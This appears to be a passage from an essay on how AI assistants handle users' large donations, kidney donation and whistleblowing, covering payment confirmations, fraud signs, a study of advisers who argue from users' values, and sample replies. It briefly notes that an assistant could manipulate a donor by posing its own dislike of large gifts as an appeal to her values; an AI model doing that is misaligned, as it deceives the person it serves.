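An agent can treat the gift in the same way. Asking "£20,000 from your savings account to the charity you named, today. Shall I send it?" lets the woman catch an extra zero or the wrong account, and the agent needs an answer before every payment, whoever benefits. Asking "Are you sure you can spare it?" reopens the decision, so the agent needs a particular reason to ask, such as a balance of £21,000 when she had said she had £40,000.

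Confirmation screens already exist for shopping. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November, which lets an agent pay with a user's saved card. The user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. A donor would need much the same facts, and the agent could show them without judging her choice.

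This type of confirmation catches slips but not deception. A fraud victim sees the amount she meant to send and the name the fraudster gave her, so she approves. To help her, the screen would have to show her something she doesn't know, such as that the charity isn't on the register or that the account is in a private individual's name. The agent should also be suspicious of payment details in pasted text. OpenAI wants its models to check with the user when she may have pasted in instructions without reading them carefully, and someone who alters the bank details in a real charity's email is relying on her not noticing the change.

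More confirmations don't necessarily make a gift safer. OpenAI warns that an agent which keeps asking for approval of trivial steps can teach users to approve everything automatically. If the woman has to approve the search, the form, the Gift Aid declaration and the receipt, she may well miss the extra zero in the amount and approve that too. A single confirmation just before the money is sent would probably protect her better.

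OpenAI doesn't let an agent go beyond what the user has authorised, even when that seems to be in the user's best interest. It also wants each authorisation to expire, after which the agent has to get a new one. Expiry suits recurring gifts. If the woman told her agent in January to give £500 a month and lost her job in June, a renewal in July would let her reconsider without the agent having to doubt her judgement.

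The hardest case is a user who has heard strong evidence of fraud and still tells the agent to pay. She doesn't believe the recipient is a criminal, so respecting her decision may not serve her aims. The agent can reasonably decline to make the payment, provided it tells her so plainly and explains the evidence. She can still pay through her bank, whose staff may be able to investigate. If the agent has only a vague suspicion, it should tell her and then do as she asks.

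### Disagreeing on the user's own terms

An assistant that disagrees with a plan can argue from the user's values or from someone else's. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which advisers people prefer. The researchers gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

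One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who cared more about family than achievement, the replies ran roughly as follows:

| Adviser's recommendation | Adviser's reason | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the promotion | The extra money is a way of caring for the children | 40% |
| Keep the family time | Being present is a way of caring for them | 31% |
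| Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves her free for a bigger offer later | 29% |

The most popular adviser reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. Its lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence that people like disagreement than it seems. Two of the three advisers recommended the decision that fitted the participant's values, and together they received 60% of the choices. The dissenting adviser received the other 40%, less than the 50% expected if participants had chosen between the two decisions by tossing a coin. Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the dissenter. The safer conclusion is that many people will consult an adviser who disagrees with them if it gives reasons they care about.

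Participants no longer had a clear favourite when they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies in advance. They also became warier as the adviser's role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message, and 38% about who could act for them. The figure was 40% for acting in tasks that affected others, including allocating a charitable donation. People with stronger values were less willing to let an adviser draft for them. The third with the strongest values refused 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

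Suppose an assistant thinks the woman should give less this year. It could tell her that people ought to look after themselves first, but she has given no sign of sharing that value. It could instead point out that if a long spell without work would put her in debt, keeping more now might let her save more children over her lifetime. She can judge this argument by her own standard, and she may know it's wrong because her job is secure. But an assistant could also manipulate her this way, by appealing to malaria prevention when it simply dislikes large gifts, so it should offer the argument only if it is the actual reason for its disagreement.

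### Replies to the three requests

The woman with £40,000 has asked for help giving half of it to a malaria charity. A chatbot could reply:

> I'd suggest giving through the charity's own website and typing the address yourself rather than following a link. You can check the charity's name and number on the official charity register. If you've paid at least £5,000 in UK tax this year, you can tick the Gift Aid box so the charity can claim another £5,000. If you'll need some of this money in the next year, you could split the gift into instalments. Would you like help finding the donation page?

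The reply starts with what she asked for. It presents the checks on the charity as ordinary steps in making a large gift, so they shouldn't make a sincere donor feel accused. The tax condition comes before the Gift Aid advice because a donor with a lower income could otherwise end up with a bill. The sentence about next year reminds her of possible expenses, but she doesn't have to reply to it or justify herself. The assistant could say something similar to a woman spending £20,000 on a trip, and could leave the sentence out if the donor had mentioned a year of planning. The reply doesn't praise her because she didn't ask what the assistant thought of her.

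The man who wants to give a kidney to a stranger has asked how to put himself forward:

> You can contact the living donor team at a transplant centre and tell them you'd like to donate to someone you don't know. They'll test your health and talk through your reasons, and you can withdraw at any time before surgery. In recent American figures, about 1 donor in 10,000 died within 90 days of the operation. An estimated 90 in 10,000 develop kidney failure by age 80, compared with 14 in 10,000 similar people who don't donate. Recovery usually takes three to six weeks, so it's worth asking about sick pay early. I can help you write the first email.

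This reply gives the risk of kidney failure with and without donating, so he can see how much risk donating adds. It leaves out questions about why he wants to donate, whether he has told his family and whether he is sure, because the centre will ask them. It mentions that he can withdraw so he knows that sending an email doesn't commit him to surgery.

The employee has asked for help reporting falsified safety records, and expects to lose his job:

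> I can help you write this. I'd start with what you saw yourself: which records, on what dates, and how you know they're false. I'd keep anything you only suspect separate. Who are you sending it to? The recipient can affect whether anyone acts on it and how far the law protects you, so it's worth calling a union, an employment lawyer or a whistleblowing charity first. If someone could get hurt soon, I wouldn't wait for that call before telling the safety regulator.

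The assistant asks who will receive the report only to check that it won't end up with the manager who falsified the records. It isn't challenging the user's willingness to lose his job. It suggests legal advice because he may be able to report the records and keep some protection, but if the danger to other people is urgent, it addresses that first. It offers him an outline before a finished draft because he may later regret making accusations in words that weren't his own.

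A few extra details would call for a different reply. Suppose the woman had written that a man from the charity phoned her this morning and wants the £20,000 in gift cards by tonight:

> I urge you not to buy the cards. This is very probably a scam, because someone who demands gift cards by a deadline is almost always a fraudster. If you've already sent anything, I recommend calling your bank now on the number on your card. If you'd still like to give to this charity, I can help you find its real website.

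The assistant warns her first and bluntly, because she may be about to leave for the shop. It gives the evidence so that she can recognise the same trick again, and it blames the caller rather than her judgement. In the last sentence, it treats her wish to help as sound.

If the man asked how to hide his high blood pressure from the transplant team, the assistant should decline that part:

> I won't help you hide your blood pressure, because the team needs it to work out whether you can donate safely. It may not rule you out, and they can tell you what would. If it does rule you out, I can look into other ways for you to help people who need a kidney.
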